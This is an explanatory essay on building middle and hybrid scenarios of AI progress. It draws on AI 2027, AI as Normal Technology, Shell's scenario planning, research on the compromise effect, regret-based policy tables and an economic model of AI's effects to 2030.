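# Building Hybrid and Intermediate Scenarios of Advanced AI

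## What intermediate and hybrid scenarios are

Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial intelligence will match people at most economically valuable work, a threshold many writers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They disagree about as much over what would follow. Public debate tends to reduce this range of views to two scenarios. In one, AI systems take over the job of improving AI, each advance speeds up the next, and within a few years machines outperform people at everything. In the other, AI is a powerful but familiar kind of technology that changes the economy over decades, as electricity did. Prospect magazine's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) is typical in presenting one example of each.

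Many people suspect that the future lies somewhere between these two pictures, and a middle scenario is an attempt to describe such a future in enough detail to be useful. An intermediate scenario takes a value between the two extremes, such as progress that is faster than electrification but slower than an intelligence explosion. A hybrid scenario combines some features of each picture, so every feature in it may be extreme.

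### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future to help people think or decide, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen, normally with a date or a probability. A forecaster who keeps giving 90 percent to events that do not happen is a bad forecaster, but a scenario that never occurs can still have been worth writing if its readers prepared for the right things.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommends using AGI forecasts in the same way as scenarios in defence planning. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. It is enough that the crisis is plausible and serious and would catch people unready. A probability alone is not much help to an official, because knowing that an event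 has a 20 percent chance does not show whether any particular policy would change that figure.

The scenario method comes from the Cold War, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote stories for the US military as if people living in the future had written them. Most histories put this work in the 1950s, though Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) date the method to the 1960s in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI). In France, Gaston Berger was meanwhile developing scenarios that described a future worth aiming at, to guide public policy. Pierre Wack brought scenarios into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where he began the work in 1971. Other firms had reason to copy it after the 1973 oil shock, which caught many energy companies unprepared. Shell's planners credited scenarios with a good part of the company's later success, but the evidence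 is mostly anecdotal and comes mostly from Shell. Scenario planners have long used "hybrid" for methods that combine narrative with numbers, not for scenarios that mix features of opposed futures.

A scenario can lie between two others only along some dimension. A dimension is an uncertain feature of the future that can take several values, such as how fast capabilities grow, how much of the economy uses AI, or how much control people keep over AI systems. A pole is one of the two opposed futures that a middle scenario lies between. Each pole has values on many dimensions, so a scenario can lie between the poles in several ways.

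### The rapid pole

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It may last months, which people call a fast takeoff, or it may last decades. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI: they write the code, run the experiments and eventually choose which experiments to run. Takeoff might be fast because of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Sarma and colleagues summarise a model of this loop by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which even partial automation shortens the time to full automation, possibly to a few years. They add that the result depends mostly on highly uncertain inputs.

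*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) turned the loop into a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, and three co-authors published it on 3 April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The story centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, which is a few months ahead of its rivals. *AI 2027* tracks the loop with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, then 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 in June.

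These numbers are less extreme than they look because AI 2027 assumes limits on how much AI labour can speed up progress. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a workforce of AI coders equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at thirty times human speed, but its research on algorithms goes only four times faster. Extra coding labour brings diminishing returns, and the systems are still poor at judging which experiments are worth running. The multiplier also applies only to algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which grows at its ordinary rate. In June, when algorithmic research goes ten times faster, the average of the two halves is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5, and AI 2027 puts the overall speed-up at about five. Even with a multiplier of 100, it estimates that research would get through five to ten years'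 worth of ordinary progress in 18 to 37 days and then hit the same diminishing returns and physical limits that human researchers would have met later.

In AI 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing every human at every task within a year. Chinese spies steal one of the models, the US and Chinese governments enter an arms race, and the story splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Wide use of AI has surprisingly little effect on these events. OpenBrain, the story's leading AI company, keeps its strongest systems in-house for months, and the US Defense Department adopts AI slowly because of its procurement rules. The plot follows from what one company and two governments can do with systems the public has never seen.

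*AI 2027* calls itself a "scenario forecast" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal, so it is both a scenario and a forecast. The authors have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year, while their medians (the year by which they thought the chance was even) were somewhat later, and they have since revised their dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would move faster. The authors also think the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. If those events took five years instead of one, many people would already call the result a middle scenario.

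### The gradual pole

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) about two weeks after AI 2027, by coincidence. The title has misled many readers. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean small. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict its future, and to prescribe how people should treat it. They predict that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades.

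The argument rests on diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, governments and households. Diffusion differs from deployment because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it, or may use it for very little. According to a September 2025 follow-up in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. Slides for a talk by Narayanan, also in *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages and identify a limit on the speed of each.

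| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

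The stages also feed back into one another, since developers learn what to fix by watching people use the product. Steve Newman's essay *Lab vs. Life*, published in Second Thoughts, illustrates why this matters. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about three hours of training against itself to become better at chess than any human ever. Waymo, after about twenty years of developing self-driving cars, still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow when Newman wrote. A chess game can take place entirely inside a computer, whereas a car has to learn on roads with other people on them. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess.

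They therefore do not see the speed of the technology as the main factor. They expect slow impact even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they do not think a disappointing new model or a breakthrough should change how many people accept their view. They also do not think that AI improving itself would make much difference, because the obstacles lie outside the systems, in regulation, liability and institutions that are slow to reform. They do admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives.

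Scenarios in which AI is adopted slowly have decent historical support. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first used electricity. But they warn against expecting AI to keep to that timetable, because software can be distributed almost instantly and a capable enough AI might help organisations to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect effects on labour towards the aggressive end of what economists who study the subject predict, so expecting slow adoption doesn't necessarily mean expecting small effects.

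### What the poles disagree about

Newman's title refers to the main disagreement between AI 2027 and the Princeton essay, which is where the decisive progress happens. In AI 2027 it happens in a lab, in relative isolation, while in the Princeton essay it can only come through use in the world. Newman summarizes the essay as a prediction that there is no fast path to an AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop.

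On much of the rest, the two accounts are describing different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society measurably changes. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. AI 2027 is mostly about when capabilities exist, while Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about when society changes.

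Scenarios also differ in how dangerous they are, which does not depend on pace alone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, examines accounts of "gradual disempowerment" by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. In these accounts, AI slowly erodes economic and political systems and makes collapse more likely, without any sudden seizure of power by machines. They combine the slow pace of one pole with the bad outcome of the other. Narayanan and Kapoor are relaxed about both pace and control, but they note that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other.

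### Four ways of standing between them

The simplest way to build an intermediate scenario is to choose a middle value on one dimension. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four broad classes of scenario for AI progress to 2030, developed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The slowest is a stall, in which AI can quickly do tasks that would take people hours but still makes things up and needs a lot of checking. A scenario builder might pick a point well above that and well below AI 2027, such as automated research that makes algorithmic progress two or three times faster by 2030, with no further speedup after that. Outcomes outside the two poles of the debate are also possible. The stall is one, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that capabilities will stop improving.

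A scenario can also mix across dimensions, most obviously by combining fast capability gains with slow diffusion. A lab might have an AGI-level system in 2029 while most firms in 2035 still use AI for drafting and search. Sarma and colleagues use the term "economic skeptics" for people who doubt that such capabilities would quickly transform the economy, and they treat this doubt as a distinct dimension of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something close to this mixture, though they warn that combining their view with AI 2027 can produce an incoherent hodgepodge.

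A third way is to let sectors or countries differ. AI might transform software within a few years, because a program can test code in seconds, but change hospitals slowly, because malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation limit what doctors hand over to it. The newsletter guide cites a survey in which 12 percent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* lists popular narratives about diffusion, including uneven adoption that widens the gaps between firms and regions, and says they may all be true in different sectors or over different time horizons.

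The last way to mix scenarios is across time periods. AI might spread gradually until about 2032, when research automation finally works and a takeoff begins. Or progress might be very rapid until investment dries up or chips run short, followed by a long period in which organisations absorb the AI that already exists. Even the rapid pole contains a mild version of this mix. AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight trend lines, and the effects of AI on its own development compound only from 2027.

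These distinctions matter because the scenarios call for different plans. Imagine an economy with two sectors of equal size, software and hospitals, where impact is measured as the share of working tasks that AI does after eight years. Under moderate progress everywhere, the share is 40 percent in both sectors. Under a sector mix, it is 75 percent in software and 5 percent in hospitals. The average is 40 percent either way, so nobody could tell the two worlds apart from the national figure alone. In the moderate world, a general training programme with evenly spread funding is a sensible response. In the mixed world, the same programme reaches programmers too late and spends half its budget on hospital staff whose work has hardly changed. Hospitals in that world need new rules on approval and liability, or patients will go without the benefits of AI.

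The final figure can hide a difference in timing in the same way. If the share starts at zero and rises by 5 points a year, it reaches 40 percent after eight years. It also reaches 40 percent if it rises by 1 point a year for six years and then by 17 points a year for two. But after six years, the share is 30 percent on the steady path and 6 percent on the late one. A government on the late path could easily conclude that little was happening, with two years left to prepare.

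Combining fast capability growth with slow diffusion changes the order in which policies are needed. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to what AI systems can do, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it. They think policy on jobs and education can follow observed economic effects. If capabilities and diffusion both advance at a moderate pace, both sets of measures are needed at roughly the same time. If capabilities advance much faster than diffusion, protection against cyberattacks or model theft may be urgent years before AI visibly affects employment.

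## Deciding what a middle scenario is for

The purpose of a middle scenario affects what should go into it and how likely it has to be. A finance ministry might want one to test whether its tax plans would hold up, while a parliamentary committee opening an inquiry into AI might want one that people with opposed views are willing to discuss. The same scenario would rarely suit both. A cabinet office might have a third aim, to stop the health, education and transport departments from each planning for a different future.

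### Stress tests, baselines and debates

In a stress test, planners work out how a policy would fare in each scenario. The Systems Thinker's *Turning Innovative Scenarios into Robust Strategies* describes a version for management teams. The team assumes it has already made a decision, such as entering a new market, imagines itself ten years into one scenario, and judges in "projected hindsight" whether the decision was a good one. It repeats this for the other scenarios and settles on the decisions it is most comfortable with overall. A middle scenario is useful here if it is plausible and some policy that does well at both poles does poorly in it.

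Shell used scenarios this way in 1973. Its planners were sure an oil shock was coming, but they also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusory, in which it came 5 or 15 years late. They wanted to measure how much the company would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive on time. Shell needed roughly five years to bring a new oil facility into service and 15 years to pay one off, so the dates came from the company's investments rather than a forecast. An education ministry could choose a date for AGI in the same way, based on the time it needs to train teachers and replace a curriculum.

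A shared baseline must meet a stricter standard, because departments will write budgets around it. If the education ministry expects office work to survive until 2045 and the finance ministry expects payroll taxes to collapse from 2032, at least one of them is wasting money. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that decentralised decisions lead to "management anarchy" unless managers share a view of the world. He was proud that Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand all knew what "the rapids", his name for the coming oil shock, meant. This shared view was drastic for its time. Departments may agree more easily on a middle scenario because nobody thinks it absurd, but that does not make it likely.

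When a scenario is meant to open a debate, its credibility matters more than its probability. Wack always included a scenario close to what managers already believed, because he thought they would reject a set in which every future looked alien. A note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* reports a related finding by Paul Schoemaker, a scholar of scenario planning. When he asked people to give reasons for extreme outcomes, the range of outcomes they thought possible sometimes shrank, because they did not believe the reasons. Someone who finds AI 2027 ridiculous could finish it more confident in gradual change. A less extreme scenario might do more to widen that person's view.

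### The case for and the case against

The best argument for a middle scenario is that some policies are worthwhile only there. Suppose a retraining programme for office workers takes four years to set up and two more to produce its first graduates. If AI changes office work slowly over thirty years, schools and ordinary retirement can handle most of the adjustment, and the programme is an unnecessary expense. If AI can do nearly all office work within three years, the programme opens too late and teaches skills that employers no longer need. The programme is worthwhile if AI displaces perhaps a third of office workers between the sixth and twelfth years, but a planner who considers only the slow and fast scenarios will reject it. Safety rules that tighten in stages have a similar problem, because they need enough time between stages for regulators to learn something and a reason to keep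 tightening.

The argument against a middle scenario is that people will treat it as the forecast. It can escape the criticism that each pole attracts because it offends nobody. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, by a consultant with 25 years' experience of building them, observes that managers who see a range of scenarios tend to choose the one or two closest to current conditions. They dismiss the outer ones on the grounds that these "won't happen" or that "all bets are off" if they do. This leaves the managers exposed to the events that the exercise should have prepared them for.

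The same article nevertheless recommends planning around a base case, the most likely scenario, with contingencies for the others, because people who have to make decisions deserve a specific view of the future. McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* warns managers against focusing only on the scenarios they think most likely. Its example is an energy company that tested its whole portfolio against every price scenario and put on hold the projects that made money only in the most optimistic one. The two pieces of advice are compatible if companies use the base case for budgets and the other scenarios to find out what would make the plan fail.

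A base case does not have to be a middle scenario. If half of a group of experts expects AGI within five years and the other half expects it after thirty, the average is a date that none of them expects. Surveys that ask directly for the probability of a middle scenario are a better guide to how likely it is than its position between the extremes.

### Wack's criticism

Wack objected mainly to scenarios that put different numbers on an uncertainty everyone already knows about. His example was the price of oil in 1995, which might be $20 or $40 a barrel. He called these "first-generation" scenarios and thought they did not help decision makers.

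Wack had learned this from his own failures. Shell's French company took two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil market, and combined them into four scenarios. These led to simplistic, conflicting strategies. A later set for the whole company had four scenarios with different growth rates, taxes and demand for coal and nuclear power. Each was internally consistent and together they covered a wide range, but top managers could not base any decision on them. Wack did not blame the managers, who dealt with uncertainty every time they drilled for oil. When drilling, they had geological theory and data to reason with, but the scenarios described uncertainties without giving them anything similar.

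It helped Wack's team to study the interests of the people who would decide how much oil to produce. The team sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by how much oil income they could usefully spend, and found that no country ranked high on both. Saudi Arabia, for example, could pump far more than it did, but it would have had to put the extra money in banks, where inflation would reduce its value. The planners concluded that producers would hold back output and prices would rise sharply. They did not know when or by how much, but a rise that had looked uncertain now looked almost inevitable.

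Readers learn little from AI scenarios that differ only in whether AGI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2050, because they already know the date is uncertain. Oil scenarios that differ only in price, such as $20 and $40 a barrel, have the same fault. The 2035 scenario becomes useful when it explains the delay and who gains from it. For instance, a chip shortage might leave a few companies with most of the world's computing power for seven years. Governments would then have to decide what to do about those companies, a decision they would not face in the same form in the 2028 or 2050 scenario.

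Wack was describing his own work, so his account of its success calls for some caution. He admitted that after the 1972 scenarios no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them. He also thought first-generation scenarios had some use, since his team could not have written the better ones without them. The 1972 set included a kind of middle scenario, in which producers and consumers cooperated and the world muddled through. Wack called it "a totally artificial construct" that the planners could not rationally justify, but Shell still had its main refining and marketing companies use it to check strategies designed for an oil shock.

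Scenarios that vary along a single scale can also leave out the outcome that matters. Peter Schwartz, Wack's successor at Shell, recalls in Long Now Foundation's *scenario planning for the long term* that his consultancy once gave Mexico a good scenario, a better one and a best one. The peso collapsed two weeks later. Schwartz blamed a lack of diversity in the room. He is probably right, but scenarios that ran only from good to best also gave nobody a reason to look for a disaster.

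### The pull of the middle option

Experiments on shopping support the worry that people drift towards the middle. Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar, reasoned that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can justify, and that a middle option is easy to defend as a compromise. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), he asked 372 students to choose among products that differed on two features. Some saw calculators with 8, 16 and 24 functions, and others saw calculators with 16, 24 and 32, with more functions meaning a higher chance of needing repair. When the 16-function calculator was the middle option, 48 percent of students chose it, but only 26 percent chose the same calculator when it had the fewest functions.

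Across 11 products in five categories, a product's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was the middle option. The difference was statistically significant for nine of the 11. But the calculator with 24 functions had a slightly larger share in one of the sets where it was an extreme (47 percent) than when it was in the middle (45 percent).

Simonson's test with calculator batteries is closer to what happens with scenarios. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. They also saw a third battery that was unavailable. When the third battery made the 12-hour one the middle option, 66 percent chose the 12-hour one, compared with 40 percent when it made the 14-hour one the middle option. Similarly, a pole that readers do not believe in might still make the scenario next to it look moderate.

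Officials have to defend their choices, which might make the effect stronger. Simonson told some students that the class would evaluate their decisions and promised the others confidentiality. In a pilot with 147 students, the effect was significantly stronger among those who expected to be evaluated, but in the main study the difference averaged only 2.6 points.

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect but made its size harder to estimate. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies and found that, on average, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. Undergraduates did not differ significantly from other participants, and moving the extremes further apart did not appear to matter. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) covered 142 observations, and its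 estimates varied with experimental design by up to three times the average effect. The effect was more likely when options differed on more dimensions or on non-numerical features, and less likely when people traded price against quality. Scenarios are mostly narratives that differ in many ways, so they resemble the designs that favour the effect. The 2016 analysis also found that three common measures of the effect could lead to contradictory conclusions about what strengthens it, and Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, identified flaws in a frequently used measure.

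A small change in the situation, such as paying by credit card instead of cash, can remove the effect. In *Swipe now, regret later?*, adding a third thermos bottle raised the share of people choosing the one that became the middle option from 48 to 64 percent among those paying cash. Among those paying by credit card, the share fell from 55 to 47 percent, which was not a significant change. Results for a box of chocolates were similar, with a rise from 45 to 71 percent for cash and a fall from 55 to 50 percent for credit. More detail may strengthen the effect. *Giving more detailed information about health insurance encourages consumers to choose compromise* reports an experiment in which fuller descriptions made people more likely to choose the medium level of cover. Describing every scenario in a set more fully could therefore make the middle one more attractive. The effect also seems to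 vary with age. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* describes a study of nearly 200 people aged 18 to 90 who each made three choices among three options. Young adults took the middle option 41 percent of the time and older participants nearly 61 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random.

All of these people were choosing something to buy, whereas a reader of scenarios is judging what may happen. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) connects the two by proposing that uncertain people avoid extreme judgments as well as extreme choices, which would help explain why their estimates stay too close to the first number they saw. It is reasonable to expect the same reluctance in someone reading about AGI, but the shopping experiments do not measure it, so a figure like 17.5 points should not be applied to scenarios.

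### How many scenarios to show

Advice on how many scenarios to write tries to counter the habit of choosing the middle one. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's work, warns that managers who see three scenarios along one dimension will take the middle one as the most likely, and that those given one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario will split the difference. Wack's own rule was never more than four scenarios and ideally three. Two described different worlds, and the third described what managers already expected, mainly to show how fragile those expectations were. He later thought that the six scenarios of 1972 had been "far too many". *The use and abuse of scenarios*, written by a consultant, recommends at least four, because "Show three and people always pick the middle one." That overstates the habit, since Simonson's students often chose the middle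 option but far from always.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because readers are at risk of settling on the middle scenario when the scenarios form a line, and Wack's three do not. He wanted "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". Four scenarios on a line would have the same problem, because readers could settle on the inner two. The McKinsey consultant therefore recommends at least two variables that do not depend on each other. Three uncertainties with three values each give 27 combinations, but many are impossible, and he finds that four or five usually remain. The British government's set of AI scenarios for 2030 has five.

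A larger set may help readers take its extreme scenarios seriously. *Seemingly More Extreme*, with nine studies and 9,671 participants, found that people choose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. A larger set is more likely to have several options near each end, so none of them stands out. Readers might therefore consider two rapid scenarios with different causes more fairly than just one. But they also have to remember the scenarios and test policies against them, and Wack's experience suggests that six is already too many for that.

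### When a middle scenario changes the decision

An invented example can show when a middle scenario affects a stress test. In it, a government is choosing between strict controls on the leading AI companies (policy A), reliance on existing regulators (policy B), and the retraining programme and staged safety rules described above (policy C). The table gives each policy's payoff in each world, where higher is better. The number in brackets is the policy's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for that world. In the gradual world, for instance, B is best with 9, so A, with 5, has a regret of 4.

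| Policy | Gradual world | Rapid world | Middle world | Worst regret, poles only | Worst regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (4) | 8 (0) | 3 (6) | 4 | 6 |
| B | 9 (0) | 1 (7) | 4 (5) | 7 | 7 |
| C | 6 (3) | 3 (5) | 9 (0) | 5 | 5 |

A cautious government might choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. With only the poles in the table, that policy is A, whose regret never exceeds 4. Adding the middle world raises A's worst-case regret to 6, so the government should choose C, whose worst-case regret is 5. This change depends on payoffs that are easy to slant. If A's payoff in the middle world were 5 instead of 3, its regret there would be 4 and the government should choose A again. Anyone who presents a middle scenario in support of a policy should therefore have to defend the payoffs too.

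Many middle scenarios can't change the choice at all. Suppose the payoff of every policy in the middle world is a weighted average of its payoffs at the poles. Write g(p) and r(p) for the payoffs of policy p in the gradual and rapid worlds, and G and R for the best payoffs in those worlds. The payoff in the middle world is then

m(p) = w·g(p) + (1 − w)·r(p),

where w lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every policy. Let q be the best policy in the middle world. Since g(q) is at most G and r(q) is at most R,

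m(q) ≤ w·G + (1 − w)·R.

Subtracting m(p) from both sides gives

m(q) − m(p) ≤ w·(G − g(p)) + (1 − w)·(R − r(p)).

The left side is the regret of policy p in the middle world, and the right side is a weighted average of its regrets at the two poles. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so the middle world never raises any policy's worst-case regret, and the ranking of the policies stays the same. In the example, a world exactly halfway between the poles would give A, B and C payoffs of 6.5, 5 and 4.5. Their regrets would be 0, 1.5 and 2, all well below their worst regrets at the poles.

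A middle scenario can affect this kind of test only if it is more than a blend of the poles. In the table, C has a higher payoff in the middle world than at either pole because there is both time for retraining and a need for it. A has a lower payoff than at either pole, perhaps because strict controls delay useful products without preventing a disaster. A hybrid scenario can also matter when every payoff lies between its values at the poles. If capabilities grow fast and diffusion is slow, measures against model theft may be worth about as much as in the rapid world, and employment measures about as much as in the gradual one. No single weight w fits both values, so the proof does not apply.

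The list of policies also matters. Without C, the best payoff in the middle world is 4, from B, and A's regret there is only 1, so the government would choose A with or without the middle scenario. Adding a middle scenario is of little use in this test unless someone also looks for policies that would suit it.

The middle world has a different effect under other decision rules. A government that wants the best worst-case payoff would choose A from the poles alone, since A earns at least 5 in both. With the middle world included, A and C tie at 3. A government that maximises the average payoff and considers the poles equally likely would choose A, which averages 6.5. C is not the best choice on average under any probabilities for the two poles alone, but if all three worlds are equally likely, C has the highest average, at 6 against about 5.3 for A and 4.7 for B.

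A middle world can also change which option has the highest average payoff even when its payoffs are only a blend of those at the two poles. Suppose each pole has a probability of 10 percent and the middle world 80 percent, and that the payoffs in the middle world lie three quarters of the way from rapid to gradual. B then has the highest average, 6.6 against 5.9 for A and 5.1 for C. The middle scenario changes the choice here only through its probability, so a government that chooses by average payoff needs good evidence for that 80 percent.

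## Placing a middle value on one scale

Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year at the gradual pole and by 30 percent a year at the rapid pole. The obvious choice for an intermediate scenario is the arithmetic mean, 16 percent. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 30, is about 7.7 percent. A third option is to average the doubling times. An economy growing at rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2 percent and 2.6 years at 30 percent. The mean of those is 18.8 years, which corresponds to growth of about 3.8 percent a year.

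Each of these rates is halfway between the same two poles, but they lead to very different economies.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual pole | 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| Mean of doubling times | 3.8% | 18.8 | 1.4 |
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 16% | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Rapid pole | 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

The arithmetic mean suits questions about the near future in which each percentage point counts the same. If a finance ministry thinks the two poles equally likely, its expected growth for next year is 16 percent. That rate is too low for estimating expected output in ten years. Output would be 1.2 times today's level at one pole and 13.8 times at the other, and reaching the average of 7.5 times takes growth of about 22 percent a year.

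The geometric mean suits a disagreement about how many times faster AI will make the economy grow. The middle rate is 3.9 times the slow one, and the fast rate is 3.9 times the middle one. But the result depends on whether zero means no growth at all or no growth from AI. Suppose growth without AI would be 2 percent, and the gradual and fast poles are 2.1 and 30 percent. The geometric mean of the two poles is 7.9 percent. But AI adds 0.1 points at one pole and 28 at the other, and the geometric mean of those is 1.7 points, which makes total growth 3.7 percent. If AI adds nothing at the gradual pole, this second method puts the middle at the gradual pole too.

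Averaging doubling times makes sense when the main concern is how long people have to adjust, as it is for someone choosing a career or a ministry replacing a curriculum. But the middle rate hardly depends on how fast the fast economy grows. If that economy grew by 100 percent a year instead of 30, the middle rate would rise only from 3.8 to 3.9 percent, and even if it doubled instantly, the middle rate would reach only 4.0 percent.

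A reasonable rule is to choose the scale on which equal steps matter equally to the scenario's users, and to publish the poles and the averaging method with the number. Moving a pole can change the result as much as changing the method. Some sets of scenarios, such as the OECD's four trajectories for 2030, have no single middle member.

### Setting the inputs instead

All three averages give a number without a cause, the fault Wack found in his early oil scenarios. Growth of 7.7 percent could come from AI that does a few tasks extremely well or from AI that does many tasks slightly better, and these would affect workers differently. A better method is to choose middle values for the causes and use a model to calculate growth, wages and unemployment together. Readers can then object to a particular assumption instead of the whole scenario.

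The most detailed recent example is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It presents a model of the American economy to 2030 with three settings, called modest, substantial and extreme change, and assigns no probabilities to them.

In the model, the economy consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and people perform each task many times. AI takes over or assists some of those performances and leaves the rest alone. To a first approximation, the gain in productivity is

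gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a.

Here m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, d is the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it, and a is the gain from each use, in logarithms. The 0.6 is labour's share of income before AI. In the substantial case the calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The formula multiplies capability by adoption, so a very capable system that few people use can have the same effect on productivity as a mediocre one that many use. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, as saying that an AI that "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

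This first approximation is the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them, but the difference affects who receives the gain. When AI replaces a worker on a task, the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital (machines, software and computing power). Demand for capital rises, and so does the return on it, which attracts investment, so output can rise by considerably more than productivity.

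AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62 percent of American workers. As AI reduces demand for their labour, their wages fall, but only gradually, and firms cut jobs in the meantime. People who lose cognitive jobs can look for work as electricians or nurses, but they are at a disadvantage, and employers in growing occupations need time to advertise new jobs.

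In the last part of the model, a richer economy spends more on research, which produces more ideas, but the effect by 2030 is tiny. Even in the extreme case, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

### What separates the three cases

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it 10 percent of the times they did those tasks. All three cases start from these estimates but differ in seven inputs.

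| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks by 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use by 2030 | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search in the other group of occupations (own group = 1) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
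| Share of the shortfall in workers that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The middle values were chosen in several ways. The 30 percent for tasks is the middle of a range from an earlier study that rated which tasks AI could do. The 75 percent for replacement resembles current use of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, by businesses that connect it to their own software. About three quarters of that use looks like automation, compared with about half in the ordinary chat product. The search figure of 0.08 is close to the paper's estimate for managers and professionals, who rarely leave cognitive work when they change jobs. For new tasks, the modest value matches American experience from 1987 to 2017, the extreme value assumes that AI creates none, and the substantial value is halfway between them.

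Some of these separate judgements are much better founded than others. For example, nobody has measured how quickly employers would advertise jobs during a large AI displacement. That input also helps workers, because employers in the growing occupations react fastest in the extreme case.

### The middle case is not halfway

The table below gives the results for the start of 2030. The last column shows how far the substantial case is from the modest case toward the extreme one, with 50 percent being halfway. Output and wages are relative to an economy without AI, which would grow by 2 percent a year.

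| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Position of substantial case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | 22% |
| Growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 23% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% | 16% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | 6% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | 15% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 23% |
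| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 11% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 9% |
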